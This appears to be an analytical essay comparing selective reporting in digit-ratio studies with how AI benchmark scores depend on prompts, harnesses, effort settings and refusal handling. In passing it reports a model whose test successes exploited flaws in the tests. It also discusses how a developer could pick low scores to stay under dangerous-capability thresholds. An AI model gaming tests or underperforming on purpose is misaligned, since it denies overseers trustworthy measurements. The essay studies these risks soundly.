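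Selective reporting in the original studies would affect every specification. But it would probably have pushed the results towards the positive link that researchers expected, so it can't easily explain why the link disappeared. The case against the 2003 finding is therefore strong. This removes one argument for the digit ratio as a hormone marker but doesn't affect the evidence for the sex difference.

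### A registered study of toddlers

Richards, Aydin and colleagues registered a plan for *Digit ratio (2D:4D) and maternal testosterone-to-estradiol ratio measured in early pregnancy*, which compared hormones in mothers' blood, taken at about 13 weeks of pregnancy, with their toddlers' digit ratios. They predicted that children whose mothers had more testosterone relative to oestradiol (the main oestrogen) would have lower digit ratios in both hands. They predicted no link between the hormone ratio and the difference ratio, or between any digit ratio and either hormone alone.

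Richards and colleagues' first difficulty was that direct measurements, taken with a tape measure, barely correlated with scans of the same hands (0.065 for the right ratio and −0.029 for the left). They dropped the direct measurements as unreliable. This is a sound reason, because reliability has nothing to do with the mothers' hormones, but it protects against bias only if the team made the choice before seeing which method supported the predictions. The paper doesn't give the order of events.

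The analysis also departed from the plan. The team had planned one regression in three steps, adding the control variables first, then testosterone and oestradiol, and finally their ratio. They instead ran a separate regression for each hormone measure, to keep the models simple. They also added simple correlations that were not in the plan and left out birth length because they could not obtain it. They disclosed all these changes, as well as a correction to the registration, which had misstated how many sets of direct measurements existed.

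The table shows the results for the testosterone-to-oestradiol ratio.

| Child's digit ratio | Registered prediction | Simple correlation (not in the plan) | With control variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Negative | −0.337, significant | Not significant |
| Left | Negative | −0.038, not significant | Not significant |
| Right minus left | No link | −0.285, significant | Not significant |

The two significant correlations both fit Manning's theory and would have made an attractive paper without the registered predictions. With those predictions, readers can see that one correlation contradicts the team's prediction of no link with the difference ratio, and that the only confirmed prediction comes from an unplanned analysis. In the regressions with control variables, testosterone alone was linked to a higher left ratio, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and to a lower difference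 ratio. The team had predicted neither link.

Readers still cannot tell how much the change of regression mattered, because the paper does not report the registered version. The change was probably sensible, since the final step of the planned model would have estimated at least 11 coefficients from about 37 children, too few for a reliable result. But the new model lets the effect of each hormone differ by sex and codes girls as 0, so the main coefficient for each hormone describes girls alone unless the team centred the variables, which the paper does not mention. Some links may therefore have lost significance because the estimate came from fewer children, rather than because the control variables explained them.

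Registration also could not make up for the small sample. With 41 children, the team had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so neither the significant results nor the null ones are strong evidence.

A more detailed plan could have dealt with the measurement problem, even though nobody expected the two methods to disagree so completely. For example, the team could have committed to measuring every hand by both methods, comparing how well repeat measurements agreed, and posting its choice of method before anyone linked the finger data to the hormone results.

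## The view that AI evaluation reports are open to the same selection

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model got right, but it depends on which tasks the evaluator chose, how they worded the prompts, how much computing the model could use and which answers they accepted. Most of these choices have several defensible options. Critics argue that AI developers and researchers can therefore do what digit-ratio researchers are accused of, which is to try several options and publish the one that suits them. There is good evidence that the options exist and that readers often can't tell which ones an evaluator tried, but this doesn't show that anyone chose an option because of its result.

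### From a set of questions to a published score

The firm Artificial Analysis tests AI models and ranks them on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. In November 2026, its report *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gave that Anthropic model 65 points, the highest in the ranking. A tenth of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, and this component alone involves a dozen choices.

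An evaluator has to choose a benchmark and decide how much of it to use. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from a larger test, Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis runs the 2,158 text-only questions from the larger test, whereas 272 of the HLE-Diamond questions include images, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Its index also counts only 40 of the 70 problems in the physics benchmark CritPt, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

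Evaluators also choose how to word the prompt. Artificial Analysis uses the official HLE prompt, which asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Other benchmarks have no prompt that everyone uses. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and found four different prompts, two of which told the model to think step by step. An evaluator can also put worked examples in the prompt. Artificial Analysis gives none, but *GardenBench* (2026) cites a published MMLU score that used five.

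Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. The four GPQA libraries had default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Artificial Analysis uses 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value. That exception is sensible, because a model may work badly at a temperature its developer never intended. But if the developer chose the recommended value by trying several on the same benchmark, the independent score also reflects that selection.

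Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Artificial Analysis asks each HLE-Diamond question once, but runs each CritPt problem five times and averages the results. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving any task on each of five independent attempts. Its expected score is 60% if the attempts are averaged, 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) if one success is enough, and 8% (0.6⁵) if all five must succeed. Real scores differ less than this because a model solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

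Reasoning effort determines how much a model reasons before it answers, and "(max)" in the name of the top-ranked model refers to this setting. *Behold Mythos!* lists five levels for an earlier version, Fable 5: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. One model can therefore fill several places in a ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the three highest settings of Claude Opus 5 took the top three places on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. More effort does not always give a better score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, first stated that Fable 5 did best at max effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business. Two days later Anthropic corrected this to high effort. Identifying the best level requires running at least two, and in this case Anthropic told readers which level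 scored best.

Artificial Analysis gives the model no tools on HLE-Diamond. On coding benchmarks, the evaluation harness provides a command line and limits how long the model can work. Artificial Analysis allows 500 steps on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1,000 on a scientific version, and its harness stops waiting for a command after 30 seconds unless the model runs it in the background. If time runs out on the coding benchmark FrontierCode, the grader scores the code as the model left it.

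Evaluators then have to find the model's answer and grade it. For multiple-choice tests, software usually searches the response for a letter, and a search rule that is too strict can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. HLE-Diamond has open-ended answers, so Artificial Analysis uses another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the judge. Two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if they come from different judges. Surge AI, which created the GDP.pdf benchmark to test reasoning over long documents, grades the answers with a Google model. Artificial Analysis uses the same tasks but a different judge, and it converts the documents to text and page images instead of sending the original files. It warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

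Refusals and technical errors are harder to score. Artificial Analysis retries a failed connection up to 30 times, but retrying does not get past Fable's safety filters, which block many questions about biology and cybersecurity. The full name of the top-ranked entry is "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", where "Default Fallback" means that a different Claude model answers the blocked questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the previous version, Fable 5.1, in the same way, the substitute models produced about 4% of the output.

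*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators of Fable 5 disagreed about how to count such answers. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond by the first method, with 93.18%, and 94th by the second, with 55.56%. Both methods are reasonable, since the first estimates what customers get if they turn on the substitute and the second estimates what they get from Fable 5 alone. Neither estimates how Fable 5 would have done without its filters.

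Finally, the evaluator must choose which version of the model to test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For the version 5 report, Anthropic decided case by case which of the two to test and stated which it had used. It also saved snapshots during training that it could have tested, but it reports results from the final versions unless it says otherwise.

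### How the choices multiply

Even a short list of options produces a large number of specifications. Suppose an evaluator considers two sets of questions (HLE-Diamond or the text-only version of the larger test), four prompts, three temperatures, five effort levels, tools or no tools, two graders and three treatments of refusals (use a substitute, count a failure, or leave the question out). That makes

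2 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 1,440 specifications.

The poker-hand outcome in the study by Smoliga's team had 96 alternatives. Many of the 1,440 alternatives here would give almost the same answer, and nobody would run them all. But a developer could gain a misleading advantage by choosing among as few as ten.

The table pairs each choice with its nearest counterpart in digit-ratio research.

| Choice in an AI evaluation | Typical options | Digit-ratio counterpart |
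|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and subset | Whole test, cleaned-up version, hard problems only | Which trait to study, and whether in men, women or everyone |
| Prompt wording | Official prompt or the evaluator's own | Instructions to participants, such as not to press on the scanner |
| Worked examples | None or several | None |
| Temperature | 0, 0.6 or 1 | None |
| Number of attempts | One, the average of five, the best of five | Measuring each finger once or several times |
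| Reasoning effort | Low to max | None |
| Tools | None, code, web search | None |
| Time limits | Number of steps, minutes or words | None |
| Answer extraction | Strict or lenient rule | Where each finger begins and ends |
| Grader | Software, a model or a person | Who measures the fingers, and with calipers, a scan or an X-ray |
| Refusals and errors | Retry, substitute, count as failure, leave out | Remeasuring, keeping or dropping implausible ratios |
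| Model version | Fable or Mythos, final or earlier snapshot | Right, left, mean or difference ratio |

Digit-ratio researchers also choose control variables and decide whether to fit a line or a curve. A plain accuracy score involves neither.

Reasoning effort, tools and time limits have no counterpart in digit-ratio research because they change what the model can do, whereas switching from calipers to X-rays does not change anyone's bones. A higher score with more time may reflect a real gain in performance. Choosing the best setting misleads readers mainly when the developer does not disclose it, or compares the result with that of a rival model run under worse conditions. Grading rules are more like the landmarks used to measure a finger. A lenient rule can raise the score without any change in what the model wrote, although it may also be more accurate.

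### Thirty-one choices in experiments on AI

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the most detailed version of the critics' argument. It is about behavioural experiments, in which researchers treat AI models as participants, give them economic games or moral dilemmas, and study how they respond. Vaccaro considers capability benchmarks less flexible because they have fixed test sets and standard metrics. But both depend on prompts, settings and grading rules, so much of her argument applies to benchmarks too.

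Vaccaro sorts 31 choices into seven categories.

| Category | Number of choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent selection | 5 | Model family, model version, computing budget |
| Scaffolding and environment | 5 | Memory, tools, number of agents |
| Prompt engineering | 5 | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions |
| Experimental design | 3 | Tasks, scenarios, number of responses per condition |
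| Response processing | 4 | Answer extraction, refusals, retries |
| Analysis | 6 | Definition of the outcome, exclusions, statistical test |
| Reporting | 3 | Leaving out models or pilot studies, presenting exploratory work as planned |

Every study has to make most of these decisions, and they cause bias only if the results influence them. In her table, Vaccaro describes how researchers could misuse each choice, for example by switching to another version of a model after seeing the first results, but she does not document actual cases or count how often they occur.

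Rewording prompts is one way to introduce this selection. In studies of people, the team usually fixes the materials before collecting data. In AI evaluation, a researcher may read the first responses, decide that the question was unclear, reword it and run the test again. This is often good practice, but if the researcher rewords the question only when the responses contradict the hypothesis, the final wording will favour the hypothesis, even if the researcher believes that each change made the question clearer. Gelman and Loken described this as the problem of forking paths.

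The choice of model can also affect studies that are not about AI, because scientists increasingly use language models to label data, for example to sort texts into categories. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark accuracy can disagree about individual items, and that replacing one with another can change a study's conclusions. A scientist who tries three models and keeps the labels that support a theory has selected a measurement by its result, even though each model is a defensible choice.

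### Searches that are cheap and leave no trace

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI carry a particular risk of selective reporting because researchers have many options and can try each one quickly and cheaply. Researchers who study people must recruit and pay participants, obtain ethical approval and wait for the data. She estimates that running another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. A researcher could test models from three companies and write about only one, and readers could not tell from the paper that the other two had been tested.

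Digit-ratio research shows that researchers can easily search among alternative measurements even when the data were expensive to collect. Once a team has scanned everyone's hands, it can switch from the right-hand ratio to the left-hand ratio without measuring anyone again. Expense only discourages new measurement, such as calling the participants back for X-rays. It discourages AI researchers less because they can generate new responses whenever they like. Each rerun also brings new random error, which gives them another chance of a lucky result.

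The costs can be substantial, though. At list prices, Artificial Analysis spent an average of $26.54 per task to test Fable 5.2 at max effort, and each task took about 44 minutes. One run of 100 tasks would therefore cost more than $2,600. Few academics could afford to try dozens of settings, though Anthropic does not pay list prices for its own model. An extensive search is most plausible for small models and short questions, or for developers testing their own products.

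Better evidence supports Vaccaro's claim that readers could not detect a search. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum output length. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same result, the developers had given none of these details and the outsiders 16.6%. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second score for comparison.

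Missing settings are not evidence of selection. An evaluator who ran a single test might also forget to mention the temperature, and some details may appear in a company's original report but not in the collection. Still, a reader who doesn't know which setting produced a score is unlikely to find out whether the evaluator tried others.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit, names two more specific failures. In "harness drift", two papers report scores on the same benchmark but use different harnesses, and neither specifies exactly which. In "silent subsetting", a paper tests a model on part of a benchmark without saying so or without explaining how that part was chosen. Both can happen through carelessness, but the published papers would look the same if researchers had deliberately chosen the easier tasks.

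### An experiment with 2,430 specifications

To show how much these choices could matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their next estimate towards it. Psychologists have found this effect in people many times. She varied six things:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 9, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
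| System prompt | 3: a human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
| Distance of the anchor | 3: high, medium or low |
| Way of presenting the anchor | 3: as a comparison, embedded in the question, or incidental |
| Question | 5 |
| Outliers | 2: keep or drop |

This makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each one, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index based on work by the psychologists Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman. In its original form, the index divides the change in the typical estimate by the change in the anchor. If people estimate 200 after seeing the number 100, and 360 after seeing 500, the index is (360 − 200) / (500 − 100), or 0.4. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and a negative value means it pushed the estimates away from it. Vaccaro puts the usual human range at 0.3 to 0.6.

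The models' results ranged from strongly negative to above 1. Researchers could conclude that language models show human-like anchoring, that they show none, or that their estimates move away from the anchor, depending on which specifications they reported.

The range alone exaggerates the problem, because it depends on the two most extreme of 2,430 results. If every specification had the same true value and independent errors of equal size, the highest result would still be about 3.5 standard errors above that value and the lowest about 3.5 below it. The experiment also mixes different kinds of choice, of which only the treatment of outliers is purely a matter of analysis. The nine models may really differ in how easily an anchor sways them, and one question may produce more anchoring than another. Such differences would be findings about the models, and reporting them all would not mislead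 anyone. Vaccaro calls the experiment illustrative and takes no position on whether the models have an anchoring bias.

In Vaccaro's more worrying example, a paper could state that three models from different companies all showed human-like anchoring, and most readers would take this as a sign that the result is robust. But nine models from three families can form up to 27 trios with one member from each family, and Vaccaro's other choices give 270 ways to test each trio. A researcher could search through these for a combination that shows anchoring by chance, then present it as evidence that the result is not due to chance. Readers of digit-ratio papers face the same difficulty when a link appears on both photocopies and X-rays, unless they know how many other comparisons the researchers made.

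### When a high score helps and when a low one does

In AI evaluation, the direction of any bias depends on what the evaluator wants to show.

A company launching a model usually wants high scores. *GardenBench* describes the common practice of testing new models on a set of specialised benchmarks and using the results to show their strengths, which lets providers publish good results and withhold weaker ones. A company can also raise a score by allowing more attempts, more reasoning effort or better tools.

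The incentive reverses when a low score suggests that a model is safe. In the report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons, and that it remained well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research. A developer whose model crosses such a threshold may have to add safeguards or delay a release, so it has a reason to prefer a low result. It could get one by using a weak prompt, withholding tools, stopping the model early or counting refusals as failures. It could also test the version with safety filters and present the result as the model's underlying ability.

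This describes an incentive, and Anthropic's account shows no sign that the company acted on it. Anthropic said its judgment about novel weapons was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is not the most reassuring reading of the evidence.

The two incentives can produce different reports from the same runs. In the earlier example of ten equally good settings and a true success rate of 70%, a developer that publishes the highest score will report about 72.2% on average, and one that publishes the lowest will report about 67.8%. If a safety rule sets the limit at 70%, a single run has an even chance of falling below it, but the lowest of the ten falls below it about ten times in eleven. Selecting results to stay under a limit resembles searching for p-values below 0.05, because a small change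 in the score can change the conclusion.

Low scores are also desirable when a benchmark counts bad behaviour. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 had the lowest score so far on an external test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. When a developer compares its model with a competitor's, it gains from a low score for the competitor. A researcher writing about the limits of AI may find failures more interesting than successes.

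Evaluators can introduce the same bias without hiding any results, by checking surprising scores more carefully than expected ones. A team that expects its model to do well looks for a broken tool or a faulty grading rule when the score is low, but may not look when the score is high, which leaves errors that raise the score uncorrected. A team that hopes to find no dangerous ability may instead check high scores more carefully than low ones.

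Independent testers can also end up favouring a score they already know. Epoch AI explains that companies that host open models often introduce faults, so evaluators have to experiment with the set-up and try to reproduce known scores. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but if the known score was the lucky best of several, testers who keep adjusting the set-up until they match it may get a score that is also too high.

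### Fifty benchmarks in one report

Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers about fifty capability benchmarks, including tests of coding, mathematics, chart reading, finance and medicine. A digit-ratio study that compares finger lengths with fifty traits is similar, since readers of either may remember only the most impressive results. For instance, two of the 57 correlations that Putz and colleagues published would have looked convincing on their own.

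If two models are equally good on all fifty benchmarks, each will lead on about 25 of them by chance. If the first model's developer tests each lead separately at the 0.05 level, counting only results in its favour, two or three will be statistically significant. The developer could show ten of its leads in a launch chart using only genuine scores, and the rival could do the same with ten other benchmarks.

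AI models differ in ability, so a model that leads on a chart of ten coding benchmarks may really be better at coding, not just lucky. The chart misleads if readers take it as evidence that the model is better in general, because the developer chose the tasks on which it was ahead. Repeating those ten tests would not reveal this problem, whereas repeating a digit-ratio study with new participants would probably expose a false positive.

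Publishing all fifty results lets readers see the losses, just as Putz's team let readers see its null correlations. Readers still cannot tell whether the developer ran a fifty-first test and left it out. Reuel and colleagues note that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which makes such gaps hard to identify. A benchmark may be absent because the developer never ran it, considered it outdated or disliked the result.

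An index with fixed components moves that choice from the developer to whoever compiles the index. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two benchmarks to its own index, upgraded three and removed three. Its reasons were unrelated to any particular company; one was to rely more on private questions that developers cannot train their models on. Even so, the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12. Scores from before and after the change are also hard to compare. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in September and its successor scored 65 on the new index in November, but this does not mean that the newer model was worse.

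## The view that benchmarks are protected against it

Defenders of benchmarks can accept that scores depend on settings and still reject the comparison with digit-ratio research. Every model answers the same questions, outsiders can repeat the test, and some recent gains look too large to come from a lucky choice of settings. A score also estimates how well a model performs rather than testing whether an effect exists. They can even argue that looking for the best setting is sometimes the correct method.

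### The same questions for every model

Vaccaro does not regard ordinary benchmarks as the main problem. She charts types of research by the cost of another run and the number of defensible choices. She places behavioural experiments high on choices, whether the participants are people or AI models, and benchmarks low, because their questions and metrics are fixed. These placements are her judgement, as she did not count choices or measure costs for each type.

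A strict benchmark can leave very little room for selective reporting. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 unresolved mathematical conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, in the same published harness. The Lean software checked every step of a proof, so no grader had to decide whether an answer was good enough. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with announcements that an AI has solved a famous problem, which they call "a numerator without a denominator" because outsiders don't know how many problems the AI failed to solve. To match this design, a digit-ratio team would have to fix the hand, sex and outcome in advance and report every correlation.

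Most benchmarks are looser, even when the questions hardly change. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, originally had 50 problems, 48 of them private. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text, because they kept reaching the old limit, and then retested only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026 Epoch AI corrected one problem and gave the new version only to models that had scored above 10%.

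Epoch AI also handled technical failures differently for different models. When Grok 4 had connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems, Epoch AI sent those attempts straight to scoring, which usually meant marking them wrong. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out, staff ran the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, and the model set a record of 31%. Epoch AI had practical reasons for both decisions and disclosed them. Grok 4 scored only 2%, so it probably lost little. But an organisation that wanted a particular model to win could have made such decisions in that model's favour.

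### Outsiders can repeat the test

In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems over four days. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven correctly, for a total of $36. The project published the problems, answers, source code, costs and referees' reports. By contrast, repeating a digit-ratio study means measuring new people, which took 263 interviewers for the German panel.

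Repeating an AI test can be expensive, though. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. The costs listed in its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* total about $358,500 for the twelve runs. Many academics could afford to check one published score but not to test how it changes with the settings.

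Vaccaro points out that a successful rerun shows that a reported set-up gives the reported result, but not how many other set-ups the researchers tried first. A rerun can expose luck that came from the model's random variation, because that variation will differ the second time. But a prompt that happened to suit these particular questions will suit them again, so only new questions would reveal that kind of luck.

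Two runs can produce the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 once in the web app and once in its usual harness. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded would have given a total of eight, or 17% instead of 13%.

Sometimes outsiders cannot repeat the test. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on the company's internal tests of design, data science, database work and medicinal chemistry. GPT-6 Astra scored 49.3% on the chemistry test, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47.4%. Readers have to take that small improvement on trust. An independent organisation that holds private questions, as Epoch AI does for part of FrontierMath, can keep developers from training on them and still check the scores.

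Unreleased models cause a similar problem. In a 2025 dispute over an OpenAI score of 32% on FrontierMath, the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* suggested that OpenAI had tested its best internal version, while Epoch AI could test only the public one. Epoch AI said its scores for o3 and o3-mini might also have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 against 290). An outsider without the internal version could not tell which explanation was right.

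### A rise from 5% to 97.6%

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026). That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems now kept private. The model also solved the only problem that no AI had solved before.

Picking the luckiest run could not produce a rise of that size. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 48 problems, the best of a hundred independent runs would score only about 14% on average.

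Changes to the test do not explain the rise either. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even if errors had made all 19 of those problems impossible in 2025, the two or three problems solved by the best model at the time would be only about a tenth of the 31 sound ones.

OpenAI could also have trained its models on the problems, but the improvement in mathematical ability is real. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 42% of the others. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically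 significant. GPT-6 Astra missed only one Tier 4 problem, so its scores on the seen and unseen problems could not differ much. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% without any such access.

But defenders cannot conclude that every large difference reflects the models. The next table shows ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The second, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

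| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, changing the harness raised the score by 80 points, nearly as much as the whole rise on Tier 4. The evidence from Tier 4 is convincing because the rise was large, Epoch AI's own tests had already found record scores of 19%, 31% and 38% along the way, and models from two companies reached the high scores.

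The size of the gains also doesn't protect against selective reporting when rival models have close scores. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's launch table gives it 87.8%, a difference of one problem out of 41. Fable 5 ties with its successor, Fable 5.1, by OpenAI's figure and is ahead by QbitAI's.

### Estimating a score instead of testing for an effect

A benchmark score does not test a null hypothesis, so it cannot be a false positive. A developer who picks the best of ten settings may report 72.2% for a model whose true success rate is 70%, but the model can still do most of the tasks. Defenders of benchmarks are right that this is a milder error than reporting a hormonal influence that does not exist.

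Vaccaro answers that researchers can also adjust an estimate until it looks good, so the winner's curse applies even without p-values. People also turn estimates into yes-or-no claims, such as that a model is the best in the world or has stayed below a safety limit. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying GPT-6 Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3, because it needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels. ARC Prize obtained the 96% figure with the Provider Adapter. The model's best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, which would have made the claim harder to support.

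### When the best setting is the right one

The most important difference from digit-ratio research is that evaluators often want to know what a model can do under good conditions, whereas nobody wants to know the lowest digit ratio that a person's hand can yield. A business choosing a model, or a government worried about cyberattacks, needs to know how the model performs with suitable tools and enough time.

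OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) develops this argument. Older evaluations graded a model's answer to a question. Current models work through many steps, and the harness affects how they use tools, remember earlier work and recover from mistakes. A model may finish a long task in a harness that retries failed actions but not in a simpler one. OpenAI therefore calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" when the evaluator's claim is about capability.

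OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it could solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined the attempts and described the cause of the low score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them, as its products do. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

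These settings were already in use in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the result reflects what customers get better than the official score did. OpenAI could also explain step by step why the settings helped, whereas a digit-ratio researcher who switches from the left hand to the right after a null result seldom has as good an explanation.

The argument is strongest for dangerous abilities. OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) improved its performance at simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An attacker would not be bound by the test's budget, so a fixed low one would have given false reassurance. A limit on steps can have the same effect. In OpenAI's test of exploiting recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6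 Sol succeeded 5.5% of the time with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits.

The highest score from such a search still includes luck, so evaluators should use some tasks to choose the setting and others to measure performance. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record which settings they discarded. On a small benchmark of 41 problems, this split would leave only about 8 to 12 for the final score, whose standard error could be around 15 percentage points.

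A high score may also come from cheating. When the evaluator METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers found that some of the successes exploited flaws in the tests, and removing those reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator who kept only the highest-scoring setting might have favoured one that made cheating easier.

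The choice of which scores to investigate is also biased, because a company has less reason to look for a fault that raises its score than for one that lowers it. OpenAI looked into the ARC-AGI-3 harness because the result was disappointing, and it says it found a similar fault after low scores on another public benchmark. If developers fix only the faults that lower their scores, published scores will drift upwards even if every correction is justified.

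### Best effort beside a rival's default

The elicitation argument supports a claim about one model, but not a comparison of that model at its best with a rival that had less help. OpenAI's playbook itself makes this distinction. For a controlled comparison, it recommends the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. It says that if each system runs in its own optimised set-up, the report should label the result as a comparison of whole systems.

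OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, published about three months later, falls short of this. Its ARC-AGI-3 row lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with the two changed settings. The table does not disclose that GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the official harness, or which harness was used for Claude Opus 5. If Claude Opus 5 also ran in the official harness, GPT-6 Astra's like-for-like lead over it was about 32 points, not 70.

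Critics noticed the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, both of which ARC Prize had published on launch day. The title of The Next Web's article, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, so the harness alone cannot produce a score near 100%. GPT-6 Astra also scored far higher than its predecessor in the standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%.

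The launch table shows GPT-6 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, by 57.2% to 65.0%, and on Artificial Analysis's index. Its footnotes disclose several changes of method, including the effect of the turn limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's browser score. The table therefore does not look like a simple attempt to hide bad results, but it still prints 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol beside 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the new model look seven times as successful. With the footnote's figure of 11.5%, the ratio would be a little over three.

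## How far AI scores move with the settings, and how much selection has been found

Critics and defenders of AI benchmarks agree that scores depend on settings, but not on how much or whether developers exploit this. Experiments show that an ordinary change of settings can move a score by 10 or 20 percentage points. Outsiders have found that one company privately tested dozens of versions of a model, but they never saw the scores, so they could not tell whether the company published the best one.

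### One change, opposite effects

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, test whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras put every question to every model in four set-ups, which produced 62,808 responses, and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the rest came from the wrong version of Gemini.

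| Set-up | How the model answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Reads the question and answers it | 75.9% |
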